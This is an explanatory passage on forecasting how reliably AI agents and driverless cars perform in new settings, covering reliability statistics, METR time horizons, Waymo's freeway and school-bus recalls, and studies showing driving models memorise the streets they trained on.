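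Each agent did every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team turned off the random choice of words, so any remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They also gave the agents five rewordings of every task, changed the format of tools and data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

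Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months. The gain was moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because tau-bench's customer service tasks follow set procedures, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rates. But their outcomes still varied considerably between runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggested that larger models vary more in what they do because they have more ways to approach a task.

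Most models still performed well when tools broke or formats changed, but many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. This is a problem for anyone extending a pilot, because staff in a second office will phrase their requests differently.

The improvement in matching confidence to accuracy also doesn't necessarily help people find errors. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every invoice and gets 70% of them right, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but a clerk still can't tell which invoices to check. The agent would have to report lower confidence on the invoices it gets wrong. Newer models had generally improved at this on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest had become worse.

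Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and that they ran each with a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Agents may also be less reliable in ordinary use, where developers often allow some randomness in the model's output to get better results.

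Twenty-six tasks are enough to compare models, but the rule of three suggests that an agent that passed all of them could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks. No score on this test could therefore show that an agent was ready for work that requires 99% reliability.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from capability, because two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in whether anyone can predict where they will fail. Rabanser and colleagues argue that high capability ensures reliability only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it.

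The objection is a little stronger than that. At an average of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on how the failures are spread. At 99%, it can only be between 95% and 99%, so as agents improve, two with the same average can differ less in pass^5. But the averages are measured with the benchmark's own wording and tools, and an agent that scores high there may still fail when a request is reworded. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining 1% of failures are harmless or disastrous. And the objection doesn't yet hold for work like auditing, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 69% on single runs and 44% when all eight must succeed.

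### How much work is the next nine?

A buyer whose pilot succeeds 90% of the time will want to know how long reaching 99% would take. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work comes from his time at Tesla. He told Patel that in about five years of this "march of nines", his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines". His account is firsthand, but it can't establish that each nine took equal work, because he was unsure how many there were and gave no figures for the effort each took.

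METR's *time horizons* provide some indirect evidence. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

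Under the model, an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long as its 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability divides that length by ten. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 52 seconds and 99.9% reliable on tasks of about five seconds. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so at that rate each added nine would take about two years for a task of fixed length.

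That agrees with Karpathy only if developers put in the same effort every year, so that equal time means equal work. If their effort grows each year, later nines take more work.

Ord withdrew the model's assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve in which the rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the same curve would appear if each task had a constant failure rate and some tasks were harder than others. For the buyer, the choice of curve changes how much shorter a task must be to gain each extra nine of reliability. With the values Hamilton estimated for leading models, each nine divides the feasible task length by between 13 and 46, and adding one at the same task length would take roughly two to three years at METR's original pace.

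The steps are still equal, but only because these curves behave that way at high success rates. METR measured agents' horizons at 50% and 80% success and found that both were growing at almost the same speed. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which may be right but is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured how long the third or fourth nine takes. Karpathy's rule is a reasonable guess to plan with, and better than assuming that an agent that went from 50% to 90% in a year will reach 99% a few months later.

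Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many runs to prove, even if it takes no more work to build than the last. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 90%, 300 support 99%, and 3,000 support 99.9%.

### What it takes to measure 99%

METR can't yet measure 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa, a main author of its time-horizon research, explained in a January note on the research's limitations (METR, 2026) that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which is also the number the rule of three gives. The original study had only about 170 tasks across all lengths, from a few seconds to many hours.

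The tasks must be diverse because an agent that works 99% of the time fails only on unusual cases, and a narrow set of tasks may not contain any. Running an easy task a thousand times would show that the agent is consistent on that task and little else. For the invoice agent, 300 bills drawn at random from a year's post are much better evidence than 300 from the first week of March.

Errors in the marking are just as serious. METR warns in its note that measuring a 99% horizon requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2% are impossible, even a perfect agent scores 98%, and the test would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Nearly half of the airline tasks in tau-bench had errors, although researchers had been using them to compare agents for more than a year.

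An office that compares the agent's entries with its own old ledger has the same difficulty, because clerks make mistakes too. If they entered 1% of the old bills wrongly, an agent that gets every bill right will appear to fail on 1%. Someone should recheck each apparent failure to see who was wrong, which takes little time when there are only a few. This won't find the bills where the agent repeated a clerk's mistake, because the comparison counts those as successes. The only way to find them is to recheck a sample of the bills on which the agent and the ledger agree.

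## Estimating how new conditions change the failure rate

A pilot's failure rate depends on the mix of cases at its site. With the same software, a car or an agent can fail several times as often at a second site just because it meets more of the cases it handles badly. A forecaster who knows roughly how the mix will change can estimate the effect.

### The mix formula

The overall failure rate is a weighted average. To find it, the forecaster sorts cases into types, multiplies each type's share of all cases by the failure rate for that type, and adds up the results:

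overall failure rate = sum over types of (share of cases × failure rate for that type)

Suppose 98% of the bills in the invoice agent's first office are ordinary, and the agent fails on 0.1% of them. The other 2% are unusual, such as credit notes or bills in two currencies, and it fails on 10% of those. In a second office, 10% of the bills are unusual, and another 1% are of types the agent has never processed, and it fails on half of those.

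| Type of bill | Share, first office | Share, second office | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 bills, first office | Failures per 1,000 bills, second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 89% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unusual | 2% | 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Never met before | 0% | 1% | 50% | 0 | 5.0 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 3.0 | 15.9 |

The failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.6%, although the agent handles ordinary and unusual bills just as well as before. Eight of the 13 extra failures per 1,000 bills come from kinds of bill that the first office also received, but rarely. The other five come from kinds it never received.

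A pilot measures the important failure rates least precisely. A run of 300 bills in the first office would contain about six unusual ones. If the agent got all 300 right, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its overall failure rate there, but six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on unusual bills. At 39%, failures on unusual bills alone would affect nearly 4% of all bills in the second office. Collecting 300 unusual bills as they arrive would take 15,000 bills in all, so it is much quicker to test the agent on old ones from the files.

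The 50% failure rate for new types is a guess, as it usually has to be. If the agent failed on 10% of them, the overall rate would be 1.2%, and if it failed on all of them, it would be 2.1%. In this example the guess matters less than the share of unusual bills, which the second office could count.

### Three kinds of change

A new setting may have the same situations as the pilot but in different proportions, as happened with the unusual bills. A car that has driven mostly in dry weather will drive in rain far more often in a wetter city. If the pilot included enough driving in rain to measure the failure rate in rain, the forecaster can keep the pilot's failure rates for wet and dry weather and change only the share of driving done in each.

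A new site may also have situations the system has never encountered, like a first snowfall or a handwritten bill. Each adds a line to the sum, but the pilot provides no failure rate for it.

The easiest change to miss is a familiar situation that requires a different response. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but generally not in New York City, and drivers in London keep to the left. In the invoice example, the first office might pay any bill under $500 without approval, while the second requires a manager to sign every bill. The agent would read the second office's bills perfectly but still pay the small ones without a manager's approval. If bills under $500 were 5% of the total, this difference would add five percentage points to the failure rate.

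Because the bills look familiar, nothing about them would lower the agent's reported confidence, and a test that checks only whether it reads them correctly would miss the problem. But such differences are often easy to fix, because someone at the new site can usually write the rule down before deployment.

### How often will the next case be new?

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a type the system has never handled. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of cases so far. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If an office has processed 2,000 bills and 12 types have appeared only once, the estimated chance is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. About three of the next 500 bills should therefore be of types that were not among the first 2,000.

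This works because a bill picked at random from the 2,000 has a 0.6% chance of being one of the 12 whose type doesn't appear among the other 1,999. The next bill to arrive should have about the same chance of being a new type.

With a count as small as 12, the true figure could easily be 0.3% or 1%. The estimate also depends on how the bills are sorted. Treating each supplier's layout as its own type produces far more types that appear only once than sorting by language and currency does. The types should reflect differences that could make the agent fail, and are best defined before counting.

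The estimate assumes that the next bill comes from the same stream as the earlier ones, so it applies only to the pilot site. If the next bill comes from an office in Germany, the chance that its type is new might be close to 100%, and no one could tell this from the first office's 2,000 bills. The estimate can fail even at the first office if the pilot ran from March to May and a new kind of tax form arrives in December.

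A sample of a new site's own cases gives a much better estimate. The second office could send 300 old bills, and someone could count how many are of types missing from the pilot's record, without running the agent. Three such bills would suggest a share of 1%. If there were none, the share could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service is a well-documented case of a working system entering new conditions. On 12 November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway rides at all hours around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Employees, journalists and other guests had by then been riding on freeways for more than a year, and Waymo had also tested the cars on closed courses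 and in simulation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) includes plans to extend the service to Austin and Atlanta.

According to Waymo's recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one of its cars on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of closures.

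On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes. It decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, every one that could drive on freeways without a human. (A recall of this kind is a software update, and no car has to go to a garage.)

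Waymo gave two causes for the May incidents. In some, the software did not recognise the construction zone. In others, it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause involves a situation that looks familiar but requires a different response. Moving over to avoid a hazard is often right on an open freeway, but it is dangerous when there are workers in the next lane.

The update improved how cars recognized construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. A forecaster should include this additional human support in the record of what the service needs.

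According to the filing, the return to freeways began on 25 June. The Bay Area's return apparently came later, because on 30 July Barmann (2026) wrote in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that it was still a few days away.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars drove in closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the next recall filing that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three days later three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. The next day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

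California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told the broadcaster KQED in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He pointed out that the latest incidents happened after the corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

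Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that rides on other streets continued, as did freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

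### What the incident counts leave out

The two recalls list 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in 40 days in October and early November. These counts don't show whether the June update worked, because an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars met to calculate a failure rate. If they met 100 in those 40 days, they failed at 11% of them, and if they met 10,000, at about 0.1%. Waymo's fleet grew between the two periods, and its cars may have been meeting many more closures by the autumn. The update could have made the cars less likely to fail at each closure while the number of incidents per week went up.

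The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, those that come after it may well do the same. Human drivers repeat one another's mistakes less often. One car safely passing 100 different closures is therefore much stronger evidence that the fleet can handle new ones than 100 cars safely passing the same closure.

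Outsiders can't easily judge whether better testing would have caught the problem, because nobody has published how many closures the cars met during the year of employee and guest rides. If they met 30 and handled them all correctly, the true failure rate could still have been almost 10%.

### School buses and flooded roads

The formula assumes that the failure rate for each type stays the same, but a software update can change it. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. These two rules did not conflict until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, classified themselves as blocking it, and drove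 on while its lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

Here the streets and buses were the same as before, but a change meant to improve the software had made it worse in one situation. Combining a pilot's results from several software versions could hide this.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the school bus safety violations it was reviewing had happened after the installation (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

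At least one of the later violations, in Austin, came from the remote helper's mistake described earlier. The car had stopped correctly and sent a query to the helper about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the helper answered "No". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped.

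Flooding caused another recall, of 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

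Waymo took the same approach with freeways, narrowing the operating domain so that its cars would almost never encounter a type of case with a high failure rate. This is a sensible way to protect people while engineers work on a repair, but it lowers the overall failure rate without making the cars any better at handling floods. In a city where fast roads often flood, the service would have to stop often. A forecaster who sees a pilot's reliability improve should check whether the operating domain shrank at the same time.

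### How a safe fleet can fail at road works

According to Potter, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers have, and 95% fewer serious crashes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the 82% figure came from more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, so a much larger reduction over many more miles is unlikely to come from chance. However, the comparison is Waymo's own, and it depends on choosing human drivers who face similar conditions.

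Both this record and the DMV's finding can be correct. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they would not appear in a count of injury crashes. Even if closures had caused injuries, the overall injury rate might have barely changed. Suppose one mile in 10,000 goes through a freeway closure, and the injury rate of Waymo's cars is 100 times as high there as elsewhere. Their overall injury rate would rise by only 1%, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81.8%.

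For a road worker behind the cones, the danger from each passing car would still be 100 times as high as on an ordinary street. The average describes the risk to the public as a whole, so it doesn't show that road workers are safe. The public could ride on freeways for less than eight months of the period it covers, so it also provides little evidence about freeways.

The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban reflect this. Potter reports that the agency wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. More safe miles on city streets would not provide that proof.

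### The long-tail argument

Some critics think failures like these will never run out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that driving has too many rare situations for anyone to list, and that systems that learn from data do badly on whatever the data lacks. In a 2016 interview that he quotes in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he said that cars that were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto might not cope with how people drive in New York. He also said that a person who has rarely seen a parade can work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a car might not.

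Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, has made a more statistical version of the argument, based on how many types of situation cause the rare failures. Suppose a system still fails on 1% of cases. If ten equally common types are responsible, each comes up once in 1,000 cases, and engineers can find and fix all ten fairly quickly. If 10,000 types are responsible, each comes up once in a million cases. Fixing one then removes a ten-thousandth of the failures, and the engineers may wait a very long time for the next type they find to come up again.

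The Good-Turing estimate can help show which of these applies to a pilot. In the invoice example, 12 types had appeared exactly once after 2,000 bills. If about 12 types have appeared exactly once after 20,000 bills, the chance that the next bill is a new type has fallen tenfold, to 0.06%, and new types are running out. If 100 have, the chance is still 0.5%, and the agent will keep meeting new types for a long time.

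Waymo's recalls support the argument less than they seem to. Technology writer Bob Sullivan cited the construction-zone recall to show how hard the last 1% of a problem is, but he also said that construction is "hardly a rare condition of highway driving" (Sullivan, in *As AI enteres the real world, it's going to crash into the*). Anyone could have listed road works, school buses and floods in advance. In the flood and school-bus cases, the cars also detected a need for caution but then did the wrong thing.

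The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November is a better example of the long tail, because few people would have thought to test the combination of conditions involved. A car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

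Engineers can simulate rare cases instead of waiting for them. They can rerun one road closure with thousands of different arrangements of cones, lighting and traffic. Simulation works best for situations that someone has thought of or a car has encountered. Waymo used simulation before it started freeway service and still had to recall its cars, though nobody outside the company knows how many failures the simulations prevented.

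The other reply is that a car doesn't need to understand every situation if it can tell that something is wrong and stop safely. Suppose the agent in the second office recognised four out of five bills of new types and left them for a clerk. New types would then cause one failure per 1,000 bills instead of five, and the overall failure rate would fall from 1.6% to 1.2%. The clerk would have eight more bills in every 1,000.

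A safe stop depends on the system detecting the problem, which some of the cars in the construction zones did not do. It may also depend on the person who takes over, as it did with the school bus in Austin. Stopping is also dangerous in a fast freeway lane, whereas an invoice agent can nearly always leave a bill unpaid until someone reviews it.

Rare cases have made the spread of driverless cars slower and less even, but have not prevented it. Since 2023, when Marcus wrote that letting driverless cars spread without a solution to rare cases was "insane", Waymo has expanded to many more cities, with far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. It has also withdrawn its cars from some conditions while adding cities elsewhere.

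## Testing a driving system in places it has not seen

A car that enters a second city will mostly meet familiar situations, but on streets it has never driven. How well it copes depends partly on why it drove well in the first city. It may be able to interpret any road from its sensors, or it may rely partly on *memorisation* of the roads in its training data. Memorisation does little harm in the pilot city unless the roads change, but it does not help in the next city, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the pilot's success came from it.

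A *held-out test* can help. Developers keep some places out of training and then test the system there, much as researchers hold out tasks and tools when they test agents and robots. But developers can easily hold out the wrong thing. In the standard test for one kind of driving model, they used different recordings for training and testing but allowed the same streets to appear in both.

### What the score counts

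That test, NAVSIMv1, consists of short scenes recorded on real drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Researchers use it to compare *end-to-end* models, which turn raw sensor data into a planned path within a single system. The model receives sensor data from one moment and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path, while everyone else on the road repeats what they did in the recording.

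The score runs from 0 to 100. It combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision, then multiplies the result by penalties for leaving the road or causing a crash. A plan that leaves the road scores zero for the whole scene, however smooth it is. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that human drivers score 94.8 on this test and a car that holds its speed and direction constant scores 20.7.

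### The same scenes after different training

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene, about the width of a lane. A model could train on one drive through a junction and then be tested on another drive through the same junction, with different traffic.

To keep the training and test locations separate, the researchers divided each city into regions and assigned each whole region to the training, test or validation set (used for checks during development). All four cities still appear in every set, as do rarer features such as roundabouts and drop-off zones. Only 0.2% of the new test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, all at the borders between regions.

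Poh and colleagues then trained each of four models twice, once on the original training set and once on the new one. Testing each version on its own test set gave misleading results. One model, Latent TransFuser (LTF), lost only 0.3 points, and a baseline without sensors gained 2.3, probably because the two test sets contain different mixes of scenes.

They therefore compared both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The original training data might have included other drives past the same places, but the geographic training data did not.

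| Model | Input | Score after original training | Score after geographic training | Loss | Loss where an original training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

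Ego-MLP has no sensors, so it can't recognise a place. Its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the two training sets differ in other ways, such as how many scenes come from each city. The three models with sensors lost more.

The last two columns are the best evidence that the extra loss comes from memory. In 6,769 of the scenes, a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction. In the other 1,172, none had. If the original training set had simply taught better driving, the models trained on it should have done better everywhere. They did better only where a training drive had passed. (LTF's negative figure means that the geographic version was better there, but Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.)

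On scenes it had trained on, the original DiffusionDrive had an advantage of about 7 points. This was almost the same as its 6.9-point advantage at places it had only passed on another drive, so a new drive down a known street hardly tested this model.

Most of the 3 to 6 point loss comes from scenes where the plan failed completely. The share of these scenes roughly doubled, from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, while scores on the remaining scenes hardly changed. Someone deciding whether to remove a safety driver would care much more about the doubling than about the average.

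The scoring is strict, though. On one narrow road in Pittsburgh, two models scored zero for planning a path a few decimetres too far to the left. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre. A real car replans many times in four seconds and might correct some of these errors, so the doubling in failed scenes doesn't mean crashes would double.

The four models ranked in the same order in both tests, but the gaps between their scores changed. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 points to 8.3. A buyer who compares two vendors on familiar streets may therefore be measuring how well their systems have memorized those streets.

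### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and LTF also map their surroundings as they plan, which allows a more direct check for memory. About 65% of the mapped area is out of view, either outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Poh and colleagues scored each map by dividing the area where the predicted and real roads overlap by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect map scores 1.

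With the original training, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road. With the geographic training, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. Some hidden road can legitimately be inferred, because a road that leaves the picture usually continues, which is presumably how the geographic version still scored 0.48. But the original version mapped hidden road almost as well as visible road, and hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones. It uses sensor data from a single moment, so it can't have detected them earlier in the drive.

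The models seem to remember places even without the mapping exercise. When Poh and colleagues removed it from training, DiffusionDrive lost almost the same number of points as before, and LTF lost 5.8 instead of 3.5. DrivoR, which never had a mapping exercise, still lost 3.4. A model can store something like a map without being trained to produce one, so a company's statement that its cars drive without maps is weak evidence that they don't depend on familiar streets.

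Planning also got worse on nuScenes, a separate collection of drives from Boston and Singapore. The average collision rate of a model called SparseDrive rose from 0.08% to 0.79% when the data was split so that training and test drives came from different locations.

### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache had already reached the opposite conclusion. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data and then tested DrivoR only in Pittsburgh. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

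They used the successor test, NAVSIMv2, which has two stages. The model first plans from a recorded scene, as in the earlier test. It then plans again from several computer-rendered views of the street from positions the car might have reached by then, and the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Scores are much lower on this test, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

Löwens and colleagues also tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator with invented towns. Removing two towns from training barely changed DrivoR's driving score in those towns, which was 61.0 with them in training and 61.2 without them. They concluded that memorisation was unlikely to be the main reason for the models' good results.

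Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes, with DiffusionDrive and LTF. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two models' scores fell by 10.8 and 10.6 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in the other cities. The score of the baseline without sensors fell by 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded first-stage scenes of NAVSIMv2, the two models' scores in Pittsburgh fell further, by 19.4 and 15.9 points.

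The results may conflict partly because the teams tested different models, but this is probably not the whole explanation, since DrivoR lost 9.1 points at familiar places in Pittsburgh in the comparison on shared scenes. The teams may also have removed different data, since Löwens and colleagues report a reduction of about a fifth of the training set, and Poh and colleagues about 9%. Chance may also have played a part, because NAVSIMv2 has only 174 recorded scenes from Pittsburgh. The 95% intervals that Poh and colleagues calculated for DiffusionDrive and LTF on those scenes extend at least six points in each direction, so a rise of 3.7 could easily be due to chance. Chance would have been less likely to hide a loss as large as the one Poh and colleagues found.

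The rendered views may matter most, because they place the car off the path that earlier drivers took through a junction, and remembering that path is most useful when the car is on it. If so, both results could be right. But nobody has yet compared the original and geographic versions on rendered scenes, partly because the new test areas would need new renderings, which take one to two hours per scene.

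So memory clearly inflates scores on recorded scenes, at least for these models. It is still unclear how much it helps a car that is really driving and drifts a little from any recorded path, which is what forecasters mainly care about.

The simulated towns are weaker evidence than they look. DrivoR still had about ten of the 12 towns in the training data to learn from, whereas removing Pittsburgh left only three real cities. The simulated towns may also be more alike than real cities such as Boston and Singapore.

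In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested another research model in CARLA towns where it had not trained, and its collisions there were milder than those of every other method compared. This result helps in choosing a method, but a model can outperform the others in a new town and still drive much worse there than in the towns where it trained.

### A high score without cameras

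Testing a driving system in places held out of its training doesn't guarantee a good test of driving. Löwens and colleagues showed this by replacing DrivoR's camera data with stored data from earlier drives past the same spot. The stored data showed where the road and the crossings were, but not whether a pedestrian was on the crossing or the light was red. DrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1 with the stored data, 93.7 with working cameras, and 72.9 with neither.

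This was possible because four seconds is a short time. If the human driver had already begun to brake when the scene started, the car's own speed and acceleration showed this, and the model only had to keep braking. The model also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, and a slow car is unlikely to hit anything within four seconds.

Without cameras, the model did badly on Bench2Drive, a test in which cars start from a standstill and drive whole routes in the CARLA simulator. It completed 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras. It also did badly in a set of safety tests where researchers had added vehicles to real scenes, which a car relying on memory can't know about. It scored 28.1 without cameras and 53.8 with them.

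A geographic split would not have exposed this weakness, because a model can identify the layout of an unfamiliar road well and still respond little to the traffic on it. A forecaster needs evidence of how the model handles both layout and traffic, preferably from drives that last minutes.

### Practising on a map of the next city

A driving system that fails in a new city may be easy to fix. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026) trained a model to imitate human drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model reached its goal in 42% of short scenarios. After it practiced on Singapore's map, without recordings of anyone driving there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

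A method called NOMAD starts with a lane-level map, the speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. A program uses these to generate scenarios, placing cars on the lanes and giving each a destination. The driving model then learns by *self-play*, in which copies of it drive all the cars and learn from what happens to them. A car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training took a billion steps of simulated driving, which ran in 72 hours on one high-end chip.

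Points alone would reward any driving that arrives, including driving that no human would recognise. NOMAD therefore subtracts a penalty when the model moves too far from the one that imitated Boston's drivers. In each situation, both models give every possible action a probability, and the penalty is

sum over actions of (old probability × ln(old probability / new probability))

Suppose that in a given situation the Boston model brakes gently half the time and coasts the other half. If the new model brakes 60% of the time and coasts 40%, the penalty is only 0.02. At 90% and 10% it is 0.51, and it grows without limit as the new model's probability of coasting approaches zero. NOMAD multiplies the penalty by 0.08, so the new model can still depart from the Boston model's behavior when that behavior keeps sending it into oncoming traffic.

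Wang and colleagues checked what each part contributed:

- Imitating human drivers in 3,200 Singapore scenarios, without self-play, gave a success rate of only 55%.
- Self-play in Boston helped a little in Singapore, but far less than self-play on Singapore's own map.
- Self-play in Singapore from scratch, without the Boston model, reached almost every destination but looked much less human.
- Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to the self-play improved the results only modestly.

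The map was so useful because the Boston model mostly lacked knowledge of where Singapore's lanes ran and which side to drive on, which a map supplies. Before practice, the car left the road in 36% of scenarios and collided in 3.9%. After practice, those rates fell to 0.9% and 0.7%. For the model moved from Singapore to Boston, failures fell from 63% to 14%.

All this research tested models in simulation, with no commercial fleet involved. The scenarios last nine seconds. The model receives the positions of lanes and nearby cars directly from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could recognise them through a wet camera lens. Wang and colleagues also warn that the maps omit some parking areas and contain little information about local driving customs. A success rate above 90% needs careful interpretation, because recorded human drives reached the goal only 88% of the time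 when converted into the simulator's coarse steps.

Wang and colleagues picked 4,000 Singapore scenarios at random and used 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. Unless they separated the two groups by area, many test scenarios may be on streets where the model had trained. That is a fair test if a company plans to train on the whole city's map before it launches. A forecaster should keep both numbers, using the 90% for a city where the model has trained and the 42% for one where it has not.

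### How much local data Wayve needed

Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers, has published some results from real roads. It trains one model on data from many countries and doesn't use detailed maps. When it took the model from Britain to the United States, it collected 500 hours of American driving over eight weeks, which one or two cars could do. Performance then approached the British level, according to *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a company press release reprinted by Automotive World.

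EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model did poorly at first in the United States, then improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after another 400. In Germany, its next country, the model did three times as well before any local training as it had at first in the United States. Wayve attributes this to the more varied training data, which is plausible, but German roads may also be easier for a model already trained on British and American ones.

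Wayve tested its model in Japan later in 2025. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the model's performance there doubled within a month on the company's internal measure. According to EVMagz, only 1% of the data used was local, but without the total, we can't tell how many hours that was.

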